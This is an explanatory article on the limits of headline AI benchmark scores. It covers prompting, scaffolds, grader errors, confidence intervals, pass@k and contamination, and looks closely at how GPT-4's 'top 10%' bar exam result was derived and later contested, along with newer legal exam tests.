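# How far to trust headline AI benchmark figures: the bar exam, AI-written code and capability elicitation

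## What a benchmark figure measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks range from answering multiple-choice science questions to fixing faults in real software. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A company that releases a model usually publishes its scores on many benchmarks, and the press tends to repeat one of them, which becomes the headline figure.

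OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed the model in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and was the first model to pass 80%, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini*. In April 2026, Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* reported that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall.

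The bar exam and SWE-bench figures are test scores: the model attempted a set of tasks, and a grader decided which answers were right. Google's figure is a usage statistic and doesn't come from graded tasks. It can rise because the models improved, but also because more engineers started using the tools or because the company changed what it counts as AI-generated. The announcement gives no rule for counting.

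### The parts of a score

A score such as "80% on SWE-bench" measures how a model performed in a particular experimental setup, though it reads like a fact about the model alone. Changing any other part of the setup can change the score.

Take the prompt, the text that the model receives. In zero-shot prompting the model gets the question with no solved examples. Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples ahead of the question, so that "5-shot" means five of them. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often with a phrase such as "think step by step". OpenAI used all of these for GPT-4: zero-shot for a test of Python programming, 25 examples for grade-school science, and five examples plus chain-of-thought for grade-school mathematics. On the mathematics test GPT-4 scored 92.0% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but the table lists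 GPT-3.5 with five examples and no chain-of-thought. Some of that 35-point gap may therefore belong to the prompt. (OpenAI also disclosed that it had put part of the benchmark's practice questions into GPT-4's training data.)

Newer models seem less sensitive to prompt wording, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found four different prompt templates in four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. When it varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions in the test, it could not distinguish that spread from chance.

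When a model works as an agent, as it does on SWE-bench, the evaluator also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it take many steps. Many sources call this a harness. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

The evaluator must also choose a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the test cuts it off. A related setting, effort, controls how much text the model tends to write before it stops on its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.5 matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at the highest effort. The model and tasks were the same at both settings, so the 4.3-point gain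 came from the change in effort.

The same model can score differently depending on who hosts it and how the test is run. Many evaluators use commercial hosts to run open models, and Epoch AI got different scores from different hosts for every open model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short. One never received the instruction setting the reasoning level, so low, medium and high all performed alike. The setup that runs the tasks can also fail. After Anthropic fixed faults in its own setup for one test, it recorded higher scores for two rivals' models than the rivals had published.

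A score also depends on which tasks were run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score from about 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

The grader is whatever decides that an answer is right: an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Graders sometimes reject right answers and accept wrong ones. In a simulated airline-service task that Anthropic describes, the answer key called for refusing to change a basic-economy booking. Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first, which the airline's policy allowed, and then changed the flights, so the task counted as a failure. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that models acting as judges passed some wrong programs after researchers padded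 the code to look more complex.

A percentile depends on both the model's score and the group of test takers it is compared with. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis in which the same GPT-4 bar exam score falls near the 90th percentile among February takers in Illinois but at about the 62nd among first-time takers.

### Capability elicitation, and what the reader wants to know

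Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, scaffolding, more computing or further training. The British government's AI Security Institute lists some of the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. An evaluator can prompt the model to break the task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or have copies of it criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have, so a test that omits them can greatly underestimate what a model can do.

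How much effort an evaluator should put into drawing out a model's best performance depends on the question. Someone worried about misuse needs to know the most a model can do, since a determined attacker will use every technique available. For this purpose, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest credible scaffold and budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability.

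A firm that plans to put a model in front of customers needs to know instead what the model does in ordinary use. For this purpose, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends testing with prompts, a style of interaction and a level of difficulty that resemble those of actual use. An elaborate scaffold that customers will not have makes the score less useful.

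A buyer choosing between two models mainly wants to know which is better, so the evaluator gives both the same tasks, scoring and budget. It is harder to decide whether they should also share a scaffold, because the same scaffold may suit one model and hinder the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier steps to keep the relevant ones in view, so a shared scaffold without that feature would understate the model's ability on those exercises. But if each model gets its own scaffold, the difference in scores also reflects the skill and patience of the people who built them.

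Tailoring also risks overfitting, in which the evaluator adjusts the prompt until it happens to suit these particular questions. The International Network recommends using perhaps 70–80% of the tasks to try out settings and holding back the rest for the reported score. It lists failing to keep the two sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. OpenAI followed a version of this rule in 2023, when it designed GPT-4's exam setup on one group of exams and reported results on another.

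Headline figures seldom come with an explanation of what question the test was built to answer. A developer has an incentive to show its model at its best, but a newspaper reader will probably take the number as a forecast of how the model performs in ordinary use.

### Chance error

Suppose that every setting is fixed and the grader never errs. The score still carries chance error, because the tasks are only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the model's success rate on the pool. What the evaluator has is p, the success rate on the n questions drawn. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, a measure of how far p typically lies from the rate on the pool, is

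SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.0179, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. This interval doesn't include uncertainty about the tasks themselves. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. For a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the interval is nearly 6 points each way.

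The formula holds only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. Reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Programming tasks from the same codebase may have the same problem.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The score p can estimate either, although people who quote benchmark scores nearly always mean the second. The percentage may be the same for both, but the interval is narrower for the fixed questions because it leaves out the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the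 evidence that they differ on similar questions in general remains weak.

Comparisons need their own arithmetic. Outlook Business lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, three points behind Opus 4.5. If the two scores came from separate samples of 500 tasks, the difference would have a margin of about 5 points each way and the lead could easily be luck. Both models faced the same benchmark, though, and models tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the luck cancels. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

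SE(A−B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B) )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, task by task. With r = 0.5 the margin is about 3.5 points, still wider than the lead. With r = 0.8 it falls to about 2.2, and the lead looks real. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell which case applies. Averaging several runs, as Anthropic did with five, reduces the error that comes from a model's own inconsistency but leaves the error from the choice of tasks.

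Gaps of this size are common at the top of the rankings. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

### One attempt or many

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An estimator for it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, counts the c correct ones, and computes

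pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averages over all the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is thus the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain nothing but failures, and taking it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. For k = 1, the fraction of failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven failures and 252 ways to pick any five of the ten attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. (Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 83%, is biased.) A measure of reliability might instead require two attempts to both succeed, which is true of only 3 of the 45 possible pairs, or 7%. All three results, 30%, 92% and 7%, are correct for the same ten attempts because each uses a different definition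 of success.

Whether a one-sample or a many-sample score is relevant depends on whether anyone can pick out the good answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle who already knows the tests. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one sample each, and 77.5% with 100 samples each and the tests to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without consulting the tests, taking the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the rate was 44.5%. A programmer with a good test suite may come close to the best-of-k score, but a client choosing among five drafts of a contract, one of them sound, probably will not.

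Developers may also disclose in a footnote that a score came from selecting among several attempts. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate on the company's two-hour engineering exam, and said in a note that the system made multiple attempts and selected from among them.

### Contamination, saturation and validity

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind, in which case its score overstates its ability. OpenAI also uses the term for answers that a model can find during the test, for example by browsing the web. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk but prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

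A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum may be well below 100%, since some tasks have wrong answer keys or no possible solution. At that point, a one-point gain may come from chance or from familiarity with the benchmark's quirks.

A benchmark is valid if its score predicts the ability it is named for. Nobody can measure "mathematical reasoning" directly, so the evidence for validity is indirect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the classic check from psychology, which is that different tests of one ability should broadly agree, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds content validity, which means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. Anthropic acknowledges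 that its engineering exam leaves out collaboration, communication and the instincts that develop over years. Such gaps matter less when people take the exam, because those who pass a hard professional exam have usually picked up much of the rest along the way. There is no comparable reason to assume this of a language model, so any exam written for people, including the bar exam, is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's.

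## GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI announced GPT-4's top-10% bar exam result when it launched the model on March 14, 2023, but it did not run the exam itself. Its technical report credits collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford research centre. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes their work. The paper was released as a preprint at the launch, and a revised version appeared in a journal in April 2024.

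Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, and Michael Bommarito had already tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the exam. *GPT Takes the Bar* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% with their best prompt and settings, short of a pass, and predicted that a model would pass within 18 months. They tested GPT-4 with two co-authors from Casetext, which had just launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023) and so stood to gain from a good result. However, the team put its prompts, the model's answers and the grades it gave them online, and much of the later criticism draws on that material.

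### The exam and its 400 points

Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. It takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions, most of which describe a short fictional dispute and offer four answers. The other half is written. The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) is worth 120 points and has six legal problems, with 30 minutes for each. The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) is worth 80 points, and candidates write two pieces of the kind a lawyer would produce, such as a memo to a partner. They get a file of facts and a small library of statutes and cases, and have 90 minutes for each piece.

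Only the total score counts, so a strong MBE result can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and 270 is the most common. The examiners convert the number of correct MBE answers to points on a calibrated scale. According to Katz and colleagues, answering 62% correctly gives about 136 points, which puts a candidate on course to pass almost everywhere.

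### How the researchers gave GPT-4 the exam

Katz and colleagues used a full-length practice MBE that the NCBE had compiled from past questions. They gave the questions to an early version of GPT-4 one at a time, told it to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, and asked for its first, second and third choices. One of the two versions of the prompt also asked for a justification and a legal citation. They ran each version three times at each of three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), for a total of 18 runs of the exam.

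GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, against about 68% for human test takers and 45.1% for GPT-3.5. Its accuracy varied considerably by subject. It got 88.1% of the contracts questions right but only 61.1% of the civil procedure questions, and it did worse than the average student in constitutional law and torts.

The written questions came from the July 2022 exam, the most recent that the states had published. To help the model, the researchers split each problem into its subquestions and lightly reworded them into full sentences, because they had noticed that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote more detailed answers when given one subquestion at a time. On the performance test, they also moved the instructions to the end of the prompt. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, then marked the answers out of 6 by comparing them with "representative good answers" that state bars publish. GPT-4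 averaged 4.2 on the essays and the same on the performance test. Its worst answers included an incorrect distribution of assets from an invalid trust and a wrong analysis of the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property law rule that many human candidates also get wrong.

The 75.7% on the MBE became 157 scaled points. The points for the written half match a straight proportion: 4.2 out of 6 is 0.7, which gives 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 for the performance test. The total is

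157 + 84 + 56 = 297

Katz and colleagues note that GPT-4's total would be 298 or higher if they counted its MBE score with the best prompt and settings instead of its average. OpenAI lists 298.

On the real exam, examiners scale the written marks to the MBE so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. The scaled score for a 4.2 in July 2022 would therefore have depended on how well everyone else wrote that month, so the 140 written points are an approximation.

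### From a footnote to the top 10%

The preprint hardly discusses percentiles. In a footnote for readers unfamiliar with UBE scores, Katz and colleagues write that GPT-4's total would be "approaching the 90th percentile" on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", but they don't name the chart. OpenAI's table of exam results lists the same score as "~90th". In the abstract of its report, OpenAI describes the score as "around the top 10%", but in the introduction it omits "around" and places GPT-4 in the top 10%. Strictly speaking, a score approaching the 90th percentile is outside the top 10%.

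Press coverage varied in the same way. The ABA Journal kept the researchers' hedge in its headline, "Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile". Forbes dropped it in "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar".

OpenAI cites the score distributions behind its percentiles for most of the other exams, but not for the bar exam, which had no official distribution to cite. *UBE Percentiles*, a page by the bar-preparation company JD Advising, explains that the NCBE does not release percentiles for the UBE. Candidates instead use charts from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. The last two charts, for July 2018 and February 2019, differ widely. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February chart, while GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on the July chart.

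Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, set out this discrepancy. Eric Martínez, a law graduate and at the time a doctoral student at MIT, could find no other basis for the 90th percentile. The case for the February chart is circumstantial, but a score of 297 on a chart with 300 at the 90th percentile fits the footnote's wording very well, and the July chart doesn't fit it at all. (Fast Company Middle East reported that Katz and colleagues had given no percentile and that OpenAI may have inferred one. The preprint's footnote shows otherwise.)

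OpenAI also wrote that it plotted the lower end of each percentile range "to be conservative", but its bar exam figure matches the more flattering of the two charts.

### Who takes the exam in February

Most law students graduate in spring and sit the exam in July. Those who fail can try again in February, so a large share of the February group has already failed. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 takers were repeaters. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. In the state's February 2023 exam, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. Nationally, the pass rate was lower in February 2019 (46%) than in July (64%), according to The Bar Examiner's *2019 Statistics*.

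The same score therefore earns a very different percentile in February than in July. MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a tutor's commentary on the Illinois charts, gives the example of 140 points on the MBE, which was the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019.

Even the July group is not quite the right one, because about 23% of July takers nationally are repeaters, and they score some 16 points lower on the MBE than first-timers do. Martínez therefore estimated two further percentiles, one among first-time takers and one among people who passed. These are his results alongside the Illinois charts, for a total of 298 with 158 on the MBE and 140 on the written half:

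| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | ~68th | 86th | ~48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| People who passed (estimate) | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

Which row to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez recommending first-time takers as the fairest general comparison, and people who passed for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The February group is probably not the best choice for any question.

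On the written section, which is closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple choice is, GPT-4 scored below the median first-time test-taker and, on this estimate, near the bottom of those who passed. Its high total came from the multiple-choice section, the MBE.

### Working out the percentiles

The Illinois figures come directly from charts, but no published table covers first-time takers or people who passed, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is defined by just its mean and standard deviation.

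The NCBE reports that first-time takers average 143.8 on the MBE. Since the examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled that figure to get a mean total of 287.6. For the standard deviation he used New York, which has the most candidates of any state, and worked backwards from its pass mark and first-time pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is how many standard deviations the pass mark lies from the mean, inferred from the share of candidates who failed. His 62nd percentile for first-timers implies a σ of about 34. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.31 standard deviations, above the mean, and 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

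To get the percentile among people who passed, he removed every score below 270. Let F(x) be the share of first-time takers who score below x. The percentile is then

( F(298) − F(270) ) / ( 1 − F(270) )

A score of 270 is 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, so F(270) is about 0.302, and F(298) is 0.620. The numerator is therefore 0.318 and the denominator 0.698. Their ratio is a little over 45%, so slightly more than half of the people who passed did better than GPT-4.

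This result is the 45th percentile in the published article's results section but the 48th in its abstract and discussion. The arithmetic supports the 45th; getting the 48th would require a standard deviation of about 31.5. According to a footnote, an earlier version of the paper took the spread of scores from the Illinois data, so the 48th may be left over from that version. Much of the press coverage repeated the 48th.

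The choice of standard deviation makes a real difference to the estimates, but no plausible value supports the original claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile. Katz and colleagues mention that roughly one in five candidates fails at the first attempt. If exactly 20% of first-timers fell below New York's pass mark of 266, the standard deviation would be about 26, and GPT-4 would move up to the 66th percentile among first-timers and the 55th among those who passed. To put its score of 298 at the 90th percentile around a mean of 287.6, the standard deviation would have to be about 8. Fewer than 1% of first-timers in New York would then fail, which is implausible given actual bar exam pass rates.

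### The multiple-choice score and the prompt

Martínez tested the MBE half of GPT-4's score by running that part of the exam again. He kept the two original prompts, used five temperatures instead of three, and ran each combination five times, for 50 sittings. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, against the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

This replication is clean but narrow. Its 95% confidence interval, from 74.7% to 76.4%, applies only to these 200 questions. For bar exam questions in general, the margin is about 6 points each way. He did not regrade the written half, but Fast Company Middle East reported that he had replicated the full score of 297.

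The two original prompts resembled each other closely, so Martínez also tried a wider contrast. In one condition the model saw only "Please answer the following question", then the question and the four options. In the other it got the best-performing prompt and settings from the replication, with several example questions and worked answers added. He ran each condition five times:

| Prompt | Correct | Scaled MBE score | Percentile among first-timers (MBE) | Percentile among those who passed (MBE) |
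|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 70.9% | ~150 | 64th | 48th |
| Tailored, with worked examples | 79.5% | ~164 | 87th | 82nd |

That is a difference of 34 percentile points, among people who passed, from changing only the prompt. With the written half held at 140, the totals would be 290 and 304, both of which pass in every UBE state. On the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 34, those totals fall at about the 53rd and 69th percentiles among first-timers.

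The experiment partly supports the preprint by Katz and colleagues, which described their results as "the floor, not the ceiling". The tailored prompt showed that the results were not the ceiling. But their own prompt was worth nearly 5 percentage points over a bare question, so a lawyer who pasted only the question into GPT-4 would have been below their floor. OpenAI's choice of 298 over 297 was trivial by comparison.

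### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Rerunning the same questions cannot reveal contamination, because a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well the second time. Katz and colleagues write in the journal version that they worked with OpenAI to check for contamination. OpenAI searched its training data and reported finding none of the bar exam.

OpenAI checked for contamination with a text search. It removed everything except letters and digits from each question and from the training data. It then picked three random 50-character strings from the question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. The search did find matches in other exams, flagging 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and all of the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school admission.

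A search like this is good at catching word-for-word copies. If only half of a question's text had got into the training data unchanged, the chance that all three strings would miss it would be roughly one in eight. The search is less reliable for reworded copies because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a small difference between the two texts can hide a match. A study guide that paraphrased an old question and explained the answer would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI also searched only for the questions, not the answers, and only in data from the first and largest stage of training. It did not check the later stage, which uses human feedback, but considered contamination there unlikely because that dataset is far smaller.

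OpenAI's table of results lists the bar exam as having 400 questions, but the exam has 208 questions and is worth 400 points. This looks like a clerical slip and isn't evidence that the search went wrong, but it means the table doesn't show how many questions OpenAI searched for. Outsiders can't repeat the search without the training data.

A match does not necessarily inflate a score. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others. For the bar exam, verbatim copying seems unlikely, but looser familiarity remains possible. Martínez also questions the fairness of comparing the model with human candidates, who sit the exam without their books. He argues that a model trained on an enormous amount of text in effect takes it "open-book". That would be true even if every question were new to the model.

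### Who graded the essays

The evidence is weakest for the written half of the exam. When a state grades real bar essays, it trains its graders beforehand and gives them detailed guidelines and a point sheet listing the issues each answer should raise. The graders first mark the same 30 anonymous essays and compare results until a given mark means the same thing to all of them.

Katz and colleagues had none of this. Martínez first objects that they report no rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with the representative good answers, which come from candidates who passed, but the states don't publish the marks those answers received. Maryland's examiners say they are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect. It is hard to see how anyone could arrive at a score as precise as 4.2 by comparing GPT-4's answers with these.

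He also points out that the two graders, though experts in law, report no training in grading bar exams and knew they were reading a model's work. The preprint describes an outside check in which colleagues saw "blinded samples" and independently gave marks as high or higher. Those colleagues had no rubric or formal calibration either.

OpenAI's own results give some reason for doubt. On the three other exams where essays counted heavily, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. It scored around the 54th percentile in GRE Writing and between the 8th and 44th in two Advanced Placement English exams, which American students take in high school. OpenAI hired outside graders with relevant experience to mark those essays. The comparison isn't decisive, because an essay on a poem requires different skills from an essay on the rules of evidence, and a model trained on a lot of legal text may do better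 on legal problems.

The journal version came out about two weeks after Martínez's article and cites his earlier working paper. Katz and colleagues now concede that they could not replicate the NCBE's grading process. They add that they debated each mark and tried to be "somewhat conservative", and they invite readers to judge the answers for themselves. They also changed their account of the outside check without explaining why. They now say that the outside colleagues saw "selected samples", and they have dropped the words "blinded" and "independently". The change matters because the preprint's blinding was the only reported safeguard against graders marking GPT-4 leniently, even unintentionally.

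Small errors in grading would have large effects on GPT-4's percentile, including the 15th percentile among those who passed, the most damaging number in Martínez's paper. He calculates that if the true written score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-timers, and from the 15th to below the 5th among those who passed. He considers only errors in that direction. If the graders really were conservative and the true score was 9 points higher, the same method puts GPT-4 at about the 61st percentile among first-timers and the 44th among those who passed. On the proportional conversion, 9 points is about a quarter of a mark out of 6 on each answer, and two careful graders could easily differ by that much.

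### The margin of the pass

Establishing that GPT-4 passed requires much less precision. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark and 25 above Arizona's. With 157 points from the MBE, it needed 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270, or an average mark of about 3.4 out of 6. The graders gave it 4.2, so for it to have deserved to fail, they must have been too generous by an average of about 0.8 of a mark per answer. Its written work would then have been closer in quality to ChatGPT's, which the same graders gave 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance test, than to the 4.2 they gave GPT-4. Martínez accepts that the grades would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass. He also calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive, and estimates that GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile among first-timers.

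The percentile is the less useful number for a licensing exam. Law schools care how high an applicant scores on the LSAT, but a bar candidate gets the same licence with 271 points as with 330. Most candidates therefore have little reason to keep studying once they are confident of passing, and a rank among them partly reflects how much they chose to study beyond what they needed to pass.

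## From legal exams to legal work

When a state licenses a candidate who scored 270 points, it assumes that the candidate can also question a client, find the papers that matter and notice what is missing from them. The exam tests little of this. NCBE's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* says the multiple-choice half is meant to assess how well candidates apply legal principles and reasoning to "given fact patterns", whereas a practising lawyer usually has to assemble the facts first. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether the state's assumption would hold for a language model.

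### Bar questions in 2026

Models now score much higher on bar questions than GPT-4, which got 75.7%. In March 2026 the legal research start-up Descrybe put 200 practice MBE questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The three models scored between 88.5% and 93.5%, according to LawSites' *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026), while Descrybe's own new product got all 200 right.

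Descrybe had an interest in that contrast, which it now uses in its advertising. Its own staff ran the test, asked each system each question only once, and used GPT-5.2, a model closely related to one of the competitors, as the judge. The company concedes that the questions, which anyone can buy, may have been in the training data of all four systems. Descrybe's interest could have biased the general models' scores downward, while contamination would have raised them. A figure near 90% seems plausible for published questions of this kind.

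Taking the majority answer of the three general models would have helped surprisingly little. There were 40 questions that at least one model got wrong, and only one that all three got wrong. The models made 52 errors in total, so there were ten questions that exactly two of them got wrong. The majority would therefore have been wrong on 11 questions and right on 189, or 94.5%, one point better than the best single model.

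Vendors can also choose an easy test. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues describe how Paxton AI announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case explicitly overruled another, and simple programs that only count words do it almost perfectly.

In academic tests on law exams from other countries, the best models also perform at or near professional standard, but they do worse on written answers. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the pass mark for Taiwan's bar exam, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came close to the average score of successful candidates, though other models graded the answers. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on four Indian law exams with objective answers. But on three written papers, all five graders gave it a total 9 to 50 marks lower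 than the human answers.

Bar exam headlines will increasingly refer to a different test. In July 2026, according to NCBE (2026), ten American jurisdictions switched from the MBE to its successor, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, and others will follow over the next two years.

### Questions that give away the issue

Bar exam questions contain a lot of help for the test-taker. In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (August 2024), Barros, Moore and Barros-King gave GPT-4 many of the questions from the original bar exam study and a first-year property exam from Stetson University's law school. GPT-4 did fairly well on the bar questions and badly on the property exam.

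In one property question, Beth sells her land to Carl with a deed that reserves a right of way over a driveway for a neighbour, Abe. Most American states don't let a seller reserve such a right for a third person, which a good student should spot. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to discuss the legal issues, it listed general considerations about rights of way but never mentioned this rule. The researchers would have failed that answer. GPT-4 missed the rule again when they asked whether Abe's right was valid. It explained the rule only when they named it, and then wrongly concluded that an exception made Abe's right valid.

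Bar questions are, in their phrase, "highly prompted". The wording points to the relevant area of law, and multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options. Clients seldom identify the legal issue themselves. Consistent with this, most strong models tested on *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, scored higher on judicial exam questions than on consultations, where they had to work out what the user wanted, organise the facts and give practical advice.

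The argument that exams are a poor proxy for legal ability in machines in particular rests mainly on how models acquire broad recall. A human candidate needs months of study to develop it, but a model gets it as a by-product of training. The exam therefore rewards what is easy for a model and leaves out much of what may be hard for it, such as establishing the facts, dealing with a client and checking its own work.

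When the same researchers tried GPT-5 in August 2025, preliminary tests showed a marked improvement on both the essay and the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at bar questions and at spotting issues nobody had pointed out, so the exam score had tracked a real gain, even if it exaggerated GPT-4's level.

### Law school exams on the students' curve

Professors at the University of Maryland have given their own final exams to successive OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, earned three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D.

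The professors attributed two of o3's low grades to missing information. In administrative law, o3's training data didn't include the Supreme Court decision overruling *Chevron*, a central precedent. In secured transactions, the professors forgot to give it a key part of the exam instructions. A lawyer with a legal database would have avoided the first problem, so the low grades were partly failures of elicitation. But more material didn't always help. On a third exam, o3 did slightly worse when it also received the professor's 70,000 words of class notes.

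In spring 2026 the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* reports two A+s, three As, two more grades in the A range and a B+. The professors conclude that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse, once they allow for o3's two explained failures. They suggest that progress on legal tasks may have levelled off, but concede that the result may be noise in a small sample.

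Whether GPT-5.5 did better than o3 depends on how one combines the grades. On a common scale, where an A is worth 4 points, an A+ 4.33 and a B+ 3.33, o3 averages about 3.8 and GPT-5.5 at least 3.9. If one leaves out o3's two exams with explained failures but keeps all of GPT-5.5's exams, o3's average rises to 4.0. With only eight exams, none of these differences means much.

The exams also could not measure any improvement on the three papers where o3 earned an A+, the highest grade available. Grading may have been a little uneven too. After the o3 experiment, the professors planned to pass later answers through the school's exam software to grade "truly blindly", which implies that the earlier grading was not fully blind.

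### Harvey's benchmark of legal work

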